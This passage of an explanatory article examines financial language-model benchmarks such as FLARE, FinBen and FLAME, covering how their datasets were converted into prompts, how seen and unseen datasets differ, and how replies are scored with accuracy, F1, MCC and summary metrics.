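# Zero-shot evaluation of language models on financial benchmarks such as FLARE, and what the scores can show

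## Financial benchmarks and zero-shot testing

A financial benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test questions about financial text or data, with an answer key. Typical questions are whether a news sentence is good or bad for investors, which companies appear in a loan agreement, how much a firm's revenue grew between two years, and whether a share price will rise the next day. Researchers run several models on the same questions, check the answers against the key and publish the scores. Researchers at Wuhan University and other institutions released one such benchmark, FLARE (Financial Language Understanding and Prediction Evaluation), in 2023, together with FinMA, a language model they had trained for finance. They compared FinMA with general models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest.

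Finance has its own tests partly because the ordinary reading of a financial text can be misleading. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, give the example of a headline announcing that a company will cut 10,000 jobs. Most people would call that bad news, but an investor may see it as good news because lower costs can lift the share price. A model that judges everyday sentiment well could therefore fail a test of financial sentiment.

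### Models, prompts and training

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of each passage in a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters slightly after each prediction. The parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine the model's output. The user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model's continuation is the answer.

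A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the test item, with no worked examples. For an invented sentence from business news, it could read:

> Is this sentence positive, negative or neutral for an investor in the company? Sentence: "The retailer's quarterly sales fell by a tenth." Answer:

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples in front of the same item. With two examples it is a 2-shot prompt:

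> Is each sentence positive, negative or neutral for an investor in the company? Sentence: "The airline raised its profit forecast." Answer: positive. Sentence: "The annual meeting will take place in Oslo." Answer: neutral. Sentence: "The retailer's quarterly sales fell by a tenth." Answer:

The correct answer is "negative" for both prompts, and the model's parameters are the same. But the second prompt makes the form of the answer clear and gives some idea of where the annotators drew the line between neutral and positive. That line is often a matter of convention (the opening of a new office could reasonably get either label), so few-shot and zero-shot scores on the same dataset do not measure quite the same thing.

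Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a task. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's parameters. In instruction tuning, each example pairs an instruction with its answer. *PIXIU* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced FLARE, builds most of its examples from a template of an instruction, the input text and the correct response, in that order. After training on many thousands of such examples, a model that used to continue text in any direction tends to reply with one of the permitted labels.

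A general model, such as GPT-4, is not specialized in any field, while a finance-tuned model has had extra training on financial text or tasks. For example, FinMA is a version of LLaMA, an openly available general model from Meta, that was fine-tuned on financial instructions. Comparing FinMA with LLaMA shows what the extra training achieved. BloombergGPT cannot be tested this way because it has no earlier version without the financial training. Wu and colleagues trained it from scratch on a mixture of about half financial documents and half general text.

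### From FLUE to the Open FinLLM Leaderboard

*When FLUE Meets FLANG* (Shah, Chawla and colleagues, 2022) combined several existing financial datasets into a benchmark called Financial Language Understanding Evaluation (FLUE). Its five tasks were sentiment analysis, news headline classification, named entity recognition (finding the people, organisations and places in a text), detection of structural boundaries in documents, and question answering. Financial models of that period had well under a billion parameters and needed separate training for each task, and nobody expected them to follow written instructions for a task they had not been trained on.

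Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, in March 2023. Wu and colleagues tested it on four of the FLUE tasks and on ConvFinQA, a set of conversational questions about company earnings reports. They used few-shot prompts, with five worked examples for sentiment and headlines and twenty for named entities. They chose the number of examples that gave the best average score across all the models they compared. BloombergGPT came first on four of the five datasets, against three general models that were somewhat dated. Bloomberg released neither the model nor its financial training data, so outsiders could not repeat the tests.

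PIXIU, released in June 2023, was a response to that. It had three public parts, which were a training set called FIT (Financial Instruction Tuning), a model called FinMA, made by training LLaMA on FIT, and the FLARE benchmark. FLARE reused most of the datasets from FLUE and BloombergGPT's tests and added tasks on predicting share price movements, which PIXIU describes as closer to real financial work than reading tasks.

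The same group then expanded the collection in *FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024). In the preprint, they described 36 datasets covering 24 tasks and tested 15 models. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had 42 datasets and 21 models, mainly because they had added Spanish. FinBen includes all fifteen datasets from the final FLARE, along with newer material on fraud, bankruptcy risk, insurance claims and simulated trading.

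The Open FinLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, opened in October 2024 with 40 tasks, most of them from FinBen. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2024) describes the method as zero-shot, meaning that models face unseen financial tasks without prior fine-tuning. It presents this as a test of whether a model can generalise to finance.

The Fin AI, the research organisation that runs the leaderboard, redesigned its leaderboards in October 2026. The main one now ranks 21 models on MultiFinBen, a newer benchmark with 36 datasets (not the same 36 as in the FinBen preprint) in five languages that includes images and audio as well as text. The paper *MultiFinBen* gives the reason for the change: most existing financial tests are text-only, in one language, and "largely saturated by current models", meaning that scores are already so high that the tests barely separate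 one good model from another. *MultiFinBen* selected datasets partly by how difficult they were for advanced models. The older FLARE datasets can still be downloaded, some under new names, and The Fin AI still lists FinBen and PIXIU among its benchmarks.

### The two versions of FLARE

The name FLARE covers two different sets of tests. The version in the June 2023 preprint of *PIXIU* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues) had nine datasets and five tasks. Four were language tasks and one was a prediction task, although the preprint's abstract counts five language tasks and one prediction task. The version at NeurIPS later that year had fifteen datasets and eight tasks. The new tasks were summarisation, credit scoring, and the classification of central bank statements as hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates) or dovish (leaning towards lower ones). The NeurIPS version also added a second dataset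 for named entities.

| | June 2023 preprint | NeurIPS 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 | 8 |
| Datasets | 9 | 15 |
| Datasets with no examples in FIT | 0 | 6 |
| Examples in FIT | 136,609 | 128,640 |
| Test items for Financial PhraseBank | 9,700 | 970 |

The last row concerns Financial PhraseBank, or FPB, a set of news sentences with sentiment labels. This dataset had ten wordings of the instruction, and the tenfold difference most likely arose because the preprint counted every sentence once for each wording. Some scores also changed between the versions. The smaller FinMA, with 7 billion parameters, has an F1 of 0.86 on FPB in the preprint and 0.94 in the NeurIPS paper (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds). Anyone who quotes a FLARE score therefore needs to say which version it comes from. Below, FLARE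 means the NeurIPS version unless the text names the preprint.

The row on datasets without examples in FIT matters most for interpreting the scores. A dataset is seen if its training portion was used to train the finance-tuned model under test, and unseen if it was used only for testing. In the preprint, every dataset had a training portion in FIT. Xie and colleagues kept the six datasets added in the NeurIPS version out of FIT and used them only for testing, to see how far the models could generalise.

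The datasets that count as seen also vary among the four FinMA models in the NeurIPS paper. FinMA-7B and the larger FinMA-30B were trained only on the language tasks, so the share price datasets are unseen for them. FinMA-7B-trade was trained only on share price data, and FinMA-7B-full was trained on everything in FIT.

Xie and colleagues report all of FinMA's results as zero-shot. If the term means only that the prompt has no worked examples, this is correct for some datasets but not all. The sample prompt for FPB includes a sentence about a company's stocks plummeting after a scandal, labelled negative, which makes it a 1-shot prompt. The stricter sense of zero-shot, which Hugging Face uses for the leaderboard, also excludes training on the task, and FinMA had trained on thousands of labelled FPB sentences before it was tested on the dataset. Its FPB score is a good measure of what a model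 can do after such training, but it is not evidence of how the model performs on an unfamiliar task.

### What would have to be true

Both versions of the PIXIU paper conclude that FinMA's lead over GPT-4 and other models on most tasks demonstrates, in the words of Xie and colleagues, "the importance of tailoring the LLMs specifically for the financial domain" (LLM stands for large language model). The scores give this conclusion some support. On FPB, FinMA-7B scored 0.94 and GPT-4, a vastly larger model, scored 0.78, so FinMA's extra training must have helped.

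Fine-tuning may have made FinMA better at reading financial news. It may also have taught the model the habits of the people who labelled FPB, which would help a lot on FPB but not much elsewhere. Scores on the seen datasets cannot separate these explanations, because both predict a high score. Scores on the unseen datasets can, at least roughly, and there the order tends to reverse. On the central bank statements, GPT-4 scored 0.71 and FinMA-7B scored 0.49. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the gap and conclude that fine-tuning needs a more diverse set of financial tasks. That may be right, but it is a weaker claim than the one about tailoring in general.

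Training on a dataset did not guarantee a high score on it either. FIT included FinQA, a set of calculation questions about earnings reports, yet FinMA-7B got only 6% of the FinQA test right, against 63% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues attribute this to FinMA's base model, LLaMA, which had no mathematical datasets in its original training. If they are right, the gap between FinMA and GPT-4 partly reflects their different base models, so it cannot show whether financial training helps or hurts. A cleaner experiment would tune one copy of a model on financial instructions and another on the same amount of non-financial instructions, then test both on datasets that neither had seen.

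The test conditions would also have to match, and in the NeurIPS paper they often do not. Xie and colleagues took several of the scores for GPT-4 and BloombergGPT from earlier publications, with five or twenty worked examples in some of the prompts and none in others. Bloomberg had not released its test data, so they built test sets of the same size and label distribution and compared the scores directly. These differences probably could not explain a gap of 40 points, but they might explain a gap of three or four.

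Saying that a model understands finance is a larger claim than saying that finance training helped it, and it needs more support. The answer key has to be right, and the scoring has to count correct answers as correct. The model's training data must not include the test questions or the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Its score should stay about the same when someone rewords the instruction. The questions also have to resemble the work people in finance need done, and drawing them from financial documents does not guarantee that.

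Wu and colleagues raised this last problem before FLARE existed. They noted that benchmark makers build tests from whatever datasets are available, which don't necessarily reflect how people will use a model. Their own results suggest how much the choice of dataset can matter. On FPB, a public dataset, BloombergGPT beat its best rival by less than one point out of 100. On Bloomberg's internal test of sentiment in company news, with the same number of worked examples and the same kind of score, it won by almost 59 points. Some of that margin may exist because, as Wu and colleagues say, BloombergGPT's training data probably included the internal texts, without their labels. Still, a reader who had only the FPB result would have concluded that training on a dataset that was half financial documents made almost no difference to financial sentiment analysis.

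## How existing datasets became FLARE's test questions

FLARE's questions come from fifteen datasets that were already public. Xie and colleagues selected the datasets, asked finance experts to write instructions for them, combined the instructions and data in a fixed template, and split the results into training and test sets. Most of the datasets were not designed for large language models, so nearly every one changed somewhat in the process, and some of the changes affect what a score means.

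Some developers at the time had language models write their training examples. Xie and colleagues preferred existing datasets, partly because experts had usually labelled them and partly because data generated with ChatGPT or GPT-4 comes with limits on commercial use. However, they list one of the datasets they chose, the central bank statements, under a licence that forbids commercial use.

### Instructions and templates

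The experts wrote ten instructions for each dataset except ConvFinQA, which has only one because the questions in its conversations already vary a lot. The three share price datasets share the same ten instructions, which vary in wording. In one, the model has to determine whether a closing price "will ascend or descend", and in another it has to guess whether the price "will surge or decline". The permitted answers to both are "Rise" and "Fall".

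Xie and colleagues paired every entry in FPB, FiQA-SA and NER with all ten instructions. For the other datasets, they picked one instruction at random for each entry. They explain in the preprint that the first three datasets were small and needed the extra examples. As a result, the two sentiment datasets, FPB and FiQA-SA, supply about 47% of FIT's 128,640 examples, but just under 9% of the original entries. The proportion of examples rises to about two-thirds for FinMA-7B, which trained without the share price data, so that model ought to be good at labelling sentiment.

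Prompts written by experts can still work badly. *No Language is an Island* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reused FLARE's English datasets in a Chinese-English benchmark, and experts wrote 30 to 40 new prompts for each dataset. Ten students with a background in finance tried the prompts on various language models and rated them from 0 to 3 for accuracy, naturalness and informativeness. Hu and colleagues kept only the prompts that averaged above 2.

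The usual template consists of an instruction, a text and a response. The model receives all three during training but only the instruction and text during testing, when a program compares its output with the stored response. FinQA and ConvFinQA use a longer template, with separate fields for the context (part of a company report) and the question.

### The fifteen datasets

The table gives the test sizes from the NeurIPS paper. "In FIT" means that FinMA's training set included examples from the dataset.

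| Dataset | Input | Required answer | Test items | In FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | Sentence from financial news | Positive, negative or neutral | 970 | Yes |
| FiQA-SA | Headline or social media post | Positive, negative or neutral | 235 | Yes |
| Headlines | Headline about gold | Yes or no, for each of nine tags | 2,283 | Yes |
| NER | Sentence from a financial agreement | List of names with their types | 980 | Yes |
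| FiNER-ORD | Sentence from a news article | A label for every word | 1,080 | No |
| FOMC | Sentence from a central bank text | Hawkish, dovish or neutral | 496 | No |
| FinQA | Report text, table and question | Usually a number | 1,147 | Yes |
| ConvFinQA | The same, plus earlier questions and answers | Usually a number | 1,490 | Yes |
| ECTSum | Transcript of an earnings call | 0 or 1 for every sentence | 495 | No |
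| EDTSum | News article | Short summary | 2,000 | No |
| BigData22 | Recent prices and tweets | Rise or fall | 1,470 | Yes |
| ACL18 | Recent prices and tweets | Rise or fall | 3,720 | Yes |
| CIKM18 | Recent prices and tweets | Rise or fall | 1,140 | Yes |
| German | Customer record with 20 attributes | Good or bad | 1,000 | No |
| Australian | Customer record with 14 attributes | Good or bad | 690 | No |

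The dataset sizes don't all count different sentences. The 980 items for NER are 98 sentences, each with ten different instructions, whereas the 970 items for FPB are 970 different sentences. Repeating each sentence with ten instructions shows how sensitive a model is to their wording, but it provides much less evidence about the model's general ability than 980 different sentences would.

### Sentiment and gold headlines

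The instruction in the sample FPB prompt starts with "Analyze the sentiment of this statement extracted from a financial news article". It then lists the three permitted labels and gives the worked example about a scandal. The test sentence reports that shares in Standard Chartered rose 1.2%, Royal Bank of Scotland 2% and Barclays 1.7%. The expected answer is "Positive".

The sample instruction for FiQA-SA is a single question with no worked example. The larger difference is that FLARE replaced FiQA's numerical scores with three categories. FiQA's annotators had scored each text from -1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). For FLARE, scores of 0.1 and above became positive, scores below -0.1 became negative, and everything between became neutral, so a headline scored 0.15 has the same label as one scored 0.95 but a different label from one scored 0.09. FLARE therefore cannot show whether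 a model recognises how strong a sentiment is. *FinBen* partly makes up for this with another sentiment dataset, TSA, for which Xie and colleagues report the size of models' numerical errors.

The Headlines dataset has 11,412 headlines from 2000 to 2019 about gold. Nine tags record whether a headline mentions the price, whether the price rose, fell or stayed stable, whether the news concerns the past or the future, and whether the headline compares gold with another asset. FLARE turns each tag into a separate question with the answer "Yes" or "No".

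The documentation of the FinLLM Leaderboard has two such questions for the headline "dec. gold up $2.50 at $1,053.10/oz on globex". In one, the model must decide whether it can identify a "Direction Up" in the headline, which is clear enough. In the other, it must decide whether it can identify a "Price or Not", which is the name of a tag and makes little sense in a sentence. Both prompts begin with an instruction to look for signs that the gold price is increasing, which is irrelevant to whether a headline mentions a price. A model can learn what these questions mean by training on thousands of them, but in a zero-shot test it has to guess.

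Because the questions are separate, a model can also contradict itself. It can answer "Yes" both when asked whether the price rose and when asked whether it fell, and still get one of the two right.

Published sizes for this dataset differ because some authors count headlines and others count questions. The NeurIPS paper lists 2,283 test headlines, and the preprint lists 20,547 test items, nine times as many. Hu and colleagues count 102,708 questions in the full dataset, which is also nine for each of its 11,412 headlines. The leaderboard's documentation gives about 79,000, which does not fit that ratio.

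### Names and central bank statements

NER uses sentences from financial agreements that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The sample prompt defines three entity types (person, organisation and location) and specifies the answer format, a name followed by its type. It also includes one worked example, so it is 1-shot, like the FPB prompt. The example is a sentence about Elon Musk announcing a SpaceX launch from Cape Canaveral, with its three names labelled.

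The test sentence is the opening of a 1999 loan agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, which breaks off in the middle of an address. The expected answer has eight entries:

| Text | Type |
|---|---|
| SILICON VALLEY BANK | Organisation |
| Bank | Organisation |
| California | Location |
| bank | Organisation |
| 3003 Tasman Drive | Location |
| Santa Clara | Location |
| California | Location |
| 40 William St | Location |

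Most of the list is easy to predict, but a careful reader could reasonably leave out the lower-case "bank", which is an ordinary noun in the phrase "a California-chartered bank". A later section covers how far such choices make the answer keys unreliable. The original annotators also used a fourth type, for miscellaneous names, which FLARE discards.

FiNER-ORD has the same three types but requires a very different answer format. The model must write each word and punctuation mark on its own line, followed by a label. "B-PER" marks the first word of a person's name, "I-PER" marks each further word of the same name, and "O" marks anything that is not part of a name. Organisations and locations have equivalent labels. The test sentence in the sample prompt, "And all because you failed to prepare !", contains no names, so the correct answer is eight lines ending in "O".

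This format suits older programs that assign one label to each word, but it is an awkward way for a chatbot to report names. All four FinMA models scored 0.00 on FiNER-ORD, and Xie and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models consistently failed to produce the required format. A zero caused by formatting is almost no evidence of whether the models could find the names. FinMA-7B scored 0.59 on NER, where the answer is a plain list.

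The FOMC dataset is named after the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. The model gets one sentence and labels it hawkish, dovish or neutral. The main text of the NeurIPS paper mentions only hawkish and dovish labels, but the sample prompt allows all three. The neutral option makes the task harder, because the model must also decide whether the sentence expresses a position at all.

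### Arithmetic from company reports

FinQA combines text and tables from the earnings reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, with questions that experts wrote about them. The following item is invented, apart from the instruction in its first sentence:

> Given the financial data and expert analysis, please answer this question: Context: [a passage of text and a table with revenue of $200 million in 2017 and $230 million in 2018] Question: By what percentage did revenue grow from 2017 to 2018? Response: 15%

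The model has to find the two revenue figures among many others, subtract the earlier from the later, and divide the difference by the earlier figure. FLARE stores only the final answer, so a model that picks the right figures but divides incorrectly gets the same mark as one that never finds them.

ConvFinQA turns this into a conversation. A user might ask for revenue in 2018, then in 2017, and then for the difference. Xie and colleagues made each turn a separate test item, which turned 421 conversations into 1,490 items, and put the earlier questions and answers into each item's context. Those answers come from the dataset, not the model under test, so a model that gets the 2018 figure wrong still has the correct figure when it calculates the difference. In a real conversation the mistake could carry over, so the test probably makes long calculations look more reliable than they would be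 in use.

FinMA could read at most 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the developers cut longer question-answering and share price items to that length. They tried to keep the most relevant material, but a cut can remove the figure that a question is about.

### Summaries

The original ECTSum dataset contains 2,425 transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with analysts. Experts summarized each call in bullet points. FLARE uses 495 of the transcripts and requires the model to return a list of zeros and ones instead of bullet points, with a 1 for each sentence that belongs in the summary.

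Each digit in the model's answer is matched to a sentence by position, so one missing digit puts every later digit next to the wrong sentence. For a long transcript, the task therefore partly tests whether the model can keep count. All the models in the main comparison, including GPT-4, scored 0.00 for overlap with the reference summaries, so these scores cannot show which model is better at picking out what matters in an earnings call.

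EDTSum has 2,000 news articles, which the model summarizes in its own words. The reference answer is the article's headline. But the instruction is to express "the main ideas and crucial details" in a shorter text, and a headline normally leaves out most of the details. A summary that follows the instruction well in three informative sentences will differ more from the reference than a single line will.

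### Share prices

The sample prompt for BigData22 concerns Boeing, which appears only under its stock symbol, $ba. The model must predict whether the closing price will rise or fall on 2 November 2020. The context starts with a table of price data from 19 October on, and items in this dataset also include tweets about the company. The expected answer is "Rise".

The first row of the table has entries such as 1.2, 2.2 and -0.6, so the numbers must be relative changes of some kind, not prices in dollars. The instruction does not explain several of the column names, such as "inc-5" and "inc-30". An investor would probably want to know what the numbers meant before making a forecast.

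Xie and colleagues labelled a price change above 0.55% as a rise and one below -0.5% as a fall, and left out days with changes in between. This makes the labels more reliable, because a movement of 0.1% in either direction may be little more than noise. It also makes the task less realistic, because an investor does not know in advance whether the price will move enough to get a label. The labels ignore the size of a movement, so a gain of 0.6% counts the same as a gain of 6%.

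Hu and colleagues describe the same three datasets as having a third label, "Hold", for changes between -0.5% and 0.5%. That would be closer to the choice an investor faces. But their test sets are almost the same size as FLARE's (3,720 items for ACL18 in both, and 1,472 against 1,470 for BigData22). Restoring the days with such small changes should have made the test sets noticeably larger, so the third label may exist only in their description.

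### Credit records

The German and Australian datasets contain records of bank customers, with attributes such as credit history and checking account status. The model reads one record and labels the customer a good or bad credit risk.

A conventional credit-scoring program learns from hundreds of past customers which attributes tend to go with unpaid loans. In FLARE, all 1,000 German and 690 Australian records are test items, so neither FinMA nor GPT-4 gets any such examples, either in the prompt or from FIT. The models have to rely on general knowledge about what makes a borrower risky. They also have no information about how common bad risks are among the bank's customers, which a conventional program would learn from the training records. A low score on these datasets is therefore weaker evidence against a language model than against a conventional program.

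### Training, validation and test portions

Datasets in FIT are split into three portions. FPB's 4,845 sentences, for example, were divided into 3,100 for training, 775 for validation and 970 for testing. The developers used the validation portion to choose which saved version of FinMA to keep. FIT's published total of 128,640 examples covers all three portions, so FinMA learned from fewer examples than that.

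FPB, FiQA-SA, Headlines and NER were split randomly. This gives the test portion roughly the same mix of texts as the training portion, but it can also put near-copies in both when the material is repetitive. Headlines about the daily gold price, for example, often differ in little more than the numbers. The share price datasets were split by date, with the latest days in the test portion. A random split would have let FinMA train on days after the ones it had to predict.

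The two versions of the paper sometimes give different sizes for the same test set. For ConvFinQA, the preprint lists 2,161 test items and the NeurIPS paper lists 1,490, yet the three FinMA models that appear in both versions have identical scores. The most likely explanation is that only the published count changed.

### Seen and unseen datasets

FinMA's six test-only datasets are FOMC, FiNER-ORD, ECTSum, EDTSum, German and Australian, and the other nine are in FIT.

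On a seen dataset, FinMA has an advantage over a general model because it was trained on the same kind of text, with labels from the same annotators, and on the same instructions. The preprint's FPB test, for example, uses the same ten instructions as FinMA's training. GPT-4 had no such training on the wording. Part of FinMA's lead on seen datasets could therefore come from familiarity with the prompts, but the published scores do not show how much.

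Some of the unseen datasets resemble FinMA's training data more than others. FiNER-ORD has the same types of name as NER, and labelling a sentence as hawkish or dovish resembles labelling it as positive or negative, but FIT contains nothing like credit records or summarisation. Some of the unseen datasets also require answers in a format that FinMA was never trained to produce, such as a label for every word or a long string of digits. Poor results on the six could therefore mean that FinMA's financial knowledge does not transfer to new tasks, or only that FinMA cannot produce an unfamiliar kind of answer. FOMC allows a fairer comparison than FiNER-ORD or ECTSum because its answers are single words, like the sentiment labels in FIT.

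Whether a dataset is unseen also depends on the model. Hu and colleagues trained their own bilingual model, ICE-INTENT, on most of the German and Australian records and kept only 200 German and 139 Australian records for testing. FinMA was not trained on either dataset, so the two models' scores on German credit measure different things.

### What FinBen added and what is still missing

To build FinBen, Xie and colleagues reused datasets that earlier benchmarks such as PIXIU had already converted into instructions with responses, converted more public datasets themselves, and added three that they describe as new. These three make up about a tenth of the test data. One of them, EDTSum, had already appeared in the NeurIPS version of FLARE with the same 2,000 articles.

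The other two are further from FLARE's material. Regulations has 254 questions requiring long answers about European Union rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset). FinTrade simulates a year of trading in ten stocks, with prices, news and sentiment data. The converted datasets include tests of whether a sentence describes a cause and its effect, whether a merger went through or remained a rumour, and which environmental or social issue a news article is about.

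FinBen kept the NeurIPS paper's test sizes for the datasets it took from FLARE, as well as the zeros and ones for ECTSum and the two labels for share prices. The larger benchmark therefore has the same problems with these conversions.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that FinBen relies on American market data and English texts. FLARE and FinBen also have no datasets that require a model to value a company, build a financial forecast in a spreadsheet, audit a set of accounts or advise a client about a pension. Every FLARE prompt includes the document, record or price table that the question is about, so FLARE does not test whether a model can work out which documents are relevant, find them or notice when two of them contradict each other, as an analyst often has to do.

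## How a model's answers are read and scored

A stored answer in FLARE is usually a word, a number or a list, while a language model can reply with anything from one word to several paragraphs. Evaluators run the model on each test item, find the label or figure in its reply, compare it with the answer key, and combine the results for all items into one score. To rank models across many datasets, they also have to average the scores.

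### From reply to label

Suppose a model has to label the invented sentence "The retailer's quarterly sales fell by a tenth", and the key is "negative". Three possible replies are:

- "Negative."
- "Sales are down, so most investors would see this as negative."
- "This is bad news for shareholders."

All three replies are correct, but a scoring program that accepts only the exact string "negative" rejects them all, including the first, which has a capital letter and a full stop. Programs therefore often normalise replies before the comparison, for example by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces. The first reply then matches. A program that searches the text for a permitted label would also accept the second, but it can pick the wrong label. If it takes the first label it finds, it scores "I would not call this negative, because investors expected it, so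 neutral" as "negative", although the model's answer is "neutral". The third reply contains no label, so only a person or another language model could score it correctly.

According to the documentation of PIXIU's evaluation software, automatic scoring of tasks such as NER relies on fixed patterns that may miss the relevant information in a zero-shot reply, so scores can be lower than earlier ones based on human annotation.

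The settings for generating replies also affect scores. In *FinBen*, Xie and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. A model that reasons at length could reach that limit before giving its answer, and the scoring program would then have no answer to extract.

For the NeurIPS version of the PIXIU paper, Xie and colleagues had people read the replies from some of FinMA's competitors. They explain that models without fine-tuning fail to give the predefined answers, whereas a program could score all of FinMA's replies. Using different methods was probably fair on the seen datasets, where training had taught FinMA the exact labels. On unseen datasets it could put FinMA at a disadvantage, because competitors could get credit for replies such as "bad news for shareholders", which a person can accept as "negative" but a program can't. Human reading also requires judgement, for example about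 whether "mixed, but leaning positive" means positive or neutral, and it must be repeated for every new model.

A third approach uses a separate language model to extract the answer from each reply before scoring. Matlin, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) combined this with pattern-matching rules in *Finance Language Model Evaluation (FLAME)*, which tested 23 models on 20 financial datasets, all zero-shot. In their diagram, DeepSeek-R1 writes the reply and a much smaller Llama 3 model extracts the answer. Several of their prompts also make extraction easier by requiring the label on the first line and a short explanation on the second.

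An extractor can handle many more phrasings than a fixed pattern, but it can also pick the wrong label or assign a definite label to an unclear reply, so the score partly reflects the extractor's ability. It also cannot help when the model's answer is not on the list of permitted labels. Matlin and colleagues found that some models invented labels on Banking77, a set of customer service questions with 77 possible labels.

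### Accuracy and F1

Once each reply has a label, the simplest score is accuracy:

accuracy = correct answers / all answers

Accuracy hides which labels a model gets wrong. For that, evaluators calculate precision and recall for each label and combine them into F1:

precision = correct uses of the label / all uses of the label by the model

recall = correct uses of the label / all items with that label in the key

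F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In this invented example, a model labels ten sentences, of which six are neutral, three positive and one negative:

| Label | In the key | Used by the model | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Positive | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
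| Negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

The model has seven of ten right, so its accuracy is 0.70. There are two common ways to turn the three F1 values into one. Macro F1 is their plain average, here 0.48. Weighted F1 multiplies each value by the label's share of the key:

weighted F1 = 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.66

The model never labels bad news correctly, which lowers its maximum macro F1 by a third but its maximum weighted F1 by only a tenth. FLARE uses weighted F1 for sentiment and headlines. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that macro F1 is fairer when some labels are much more common than others, but they kept the metrics of earlier papers so they could compare results.

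Accuracy and F1 can rank models in opposite orders. One of the FLAME datasets, NumClaim, contains sentences from analyst reports and earnings calls, and the model has to decide whether each one makes a claim or only states facts. About 18% are claims. Matlin and colleagues report these results for two models, with F1 calculated for the "claim" label only:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
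|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX Instruct | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

Neither model would be much help to someone looking for claims, because DBRX labelled almost everything a claim and QwQ labelled almost nothing as one. QwQ's accuracy is nearly four times DBRX's, while DBRX's F1 is sixteen times QwQ's.

A model that gives every item the same label can be recognised from its accuracy and weighted F1 together. If a share *p* of the items really have that label, its accuracy is *p* and its weighted F1 is 2*p*² / (1 + *p*). FinMA-7B-trade, the version of FinMA trained only on share prices, has an accuracy of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.03 on FPB. The formula gives 0.026 for that accuracy, which rounds to the same F1. On the central bank statements its accuracy is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.10, which also matches the formula. In both tests the model almost certainly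 repeated one label throughout, so these scores measure how common that label is, not how well the model reads.

### Names, numbers and summaries

The number of answers in named entity recognition varies from text to text, so FLARE scores the task with entity F1, which applies the usual F1 formula to whole names. A name counts as correct only if its full text and type match the answer key.

The loan agreement quoted earlier has eight entities in its answer key. Suppose a model leaves out the lower-case "bank" and combines "3003 Tasman Drive" and "Santa Clara" into one location. It then lists six entities, five of which match the key. Precision is 5/6, recall is 5/8 and F1 is 0.71. A person who needed the names and addresses would probably consider the answer almost perfect.

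FinQA and ConvFinQA use exact-match accuracy, which is the share of answers that match the key after any normalisation. In the invented question about revenue growth from $200 million to $230 million, the correct answer was 15%. If the key stores it as "0.15" and the scoring program compares strings, the program gives the reply "15%" a zero, the same score it gives "40%".

The program could convert percentages to decimals, but it would also need a rule for a bare "15", which might mean 15% or $15. Rounding is also a problem. Growth from $206 million to $237 million is 15.0485...%, so "15%" matches the key only if the program allows a small difference, and a large allowance will also accept some wrong calculations. Matlin and colleagues list inconsistent rounding and decimals among the recurring errors on these tasks. For FinQA, ConvFinQA and a similar dataset, TATQA, they used a language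 model to judge the answers. Such a judge can match 15% with 0.15, but it can also accept a wrong answer that looks plausible.

FLARE scores summaries with three metrics. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that the summary shares with a reference text. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so a paraphrase can score well. BARTScore uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is given the other. Its values are negative, and higher values are better.

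These metrics do not always agree. On EDTSum, a set of news articles with headlines as references, Xie and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 score (overlap of single words) of 0.22 for Vicuna-7B, a small general model, and 0.20 for GPT-4. BERTScore reverses the order, with 0.61 for Vicuna and 0.67 for GPT-4. BERTScore can also give very different models nearly the same score. In FLAME, all 23 models have a BERTScore between 0.804 and 0.818 on EDTSum, including models that differ greatly in size and in their results on other tasks.

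### When one label is rare

Because fraud is rare, a model that detects none of it can still score highly on some metrics. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 card transactions are frauds and a model labels all 1,000 legitimate. Its accuracy is 0.995. For the label "legitimate", precision is 0.995, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.997. For "fraud", F1 is 0. The weighted F1, which weights each label by its share of the transactions, is about 0.993, while the macro F1, which weights both labels equally, is about 0.50.

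The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is much harder to inflate in this way. It uses all four possible outcomes:

- TP (true positives): frauds that the model labels as fraud
- TN (true negatives): legitimate transactions that it labels as legitimate
- FP (false positives): legitimate transactions that it labels as fraud
- FN (false negatives): frauds that it labels as legitimate

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

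A perfect model has an MCC of 1, a model that guesses has an MCC of about 0, and a model that is always wrong has an MCC of −1. For the model that labels everything legitimate, TP and FP are both 0, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which is treated as 0 by convention.

Now take a second model, which flags 15 transactions, 3 of them real frauds:

| Metric | Labels everything legitimate | Flags 15, of which 3 are frauds |
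|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.986 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| Macro F1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.34 |

The second model has lower accuracy and a lower weighted F1, but a bank would much prefer it because staff could find three of the five frauds by checking 15 transactions.

### The fraud and credit results

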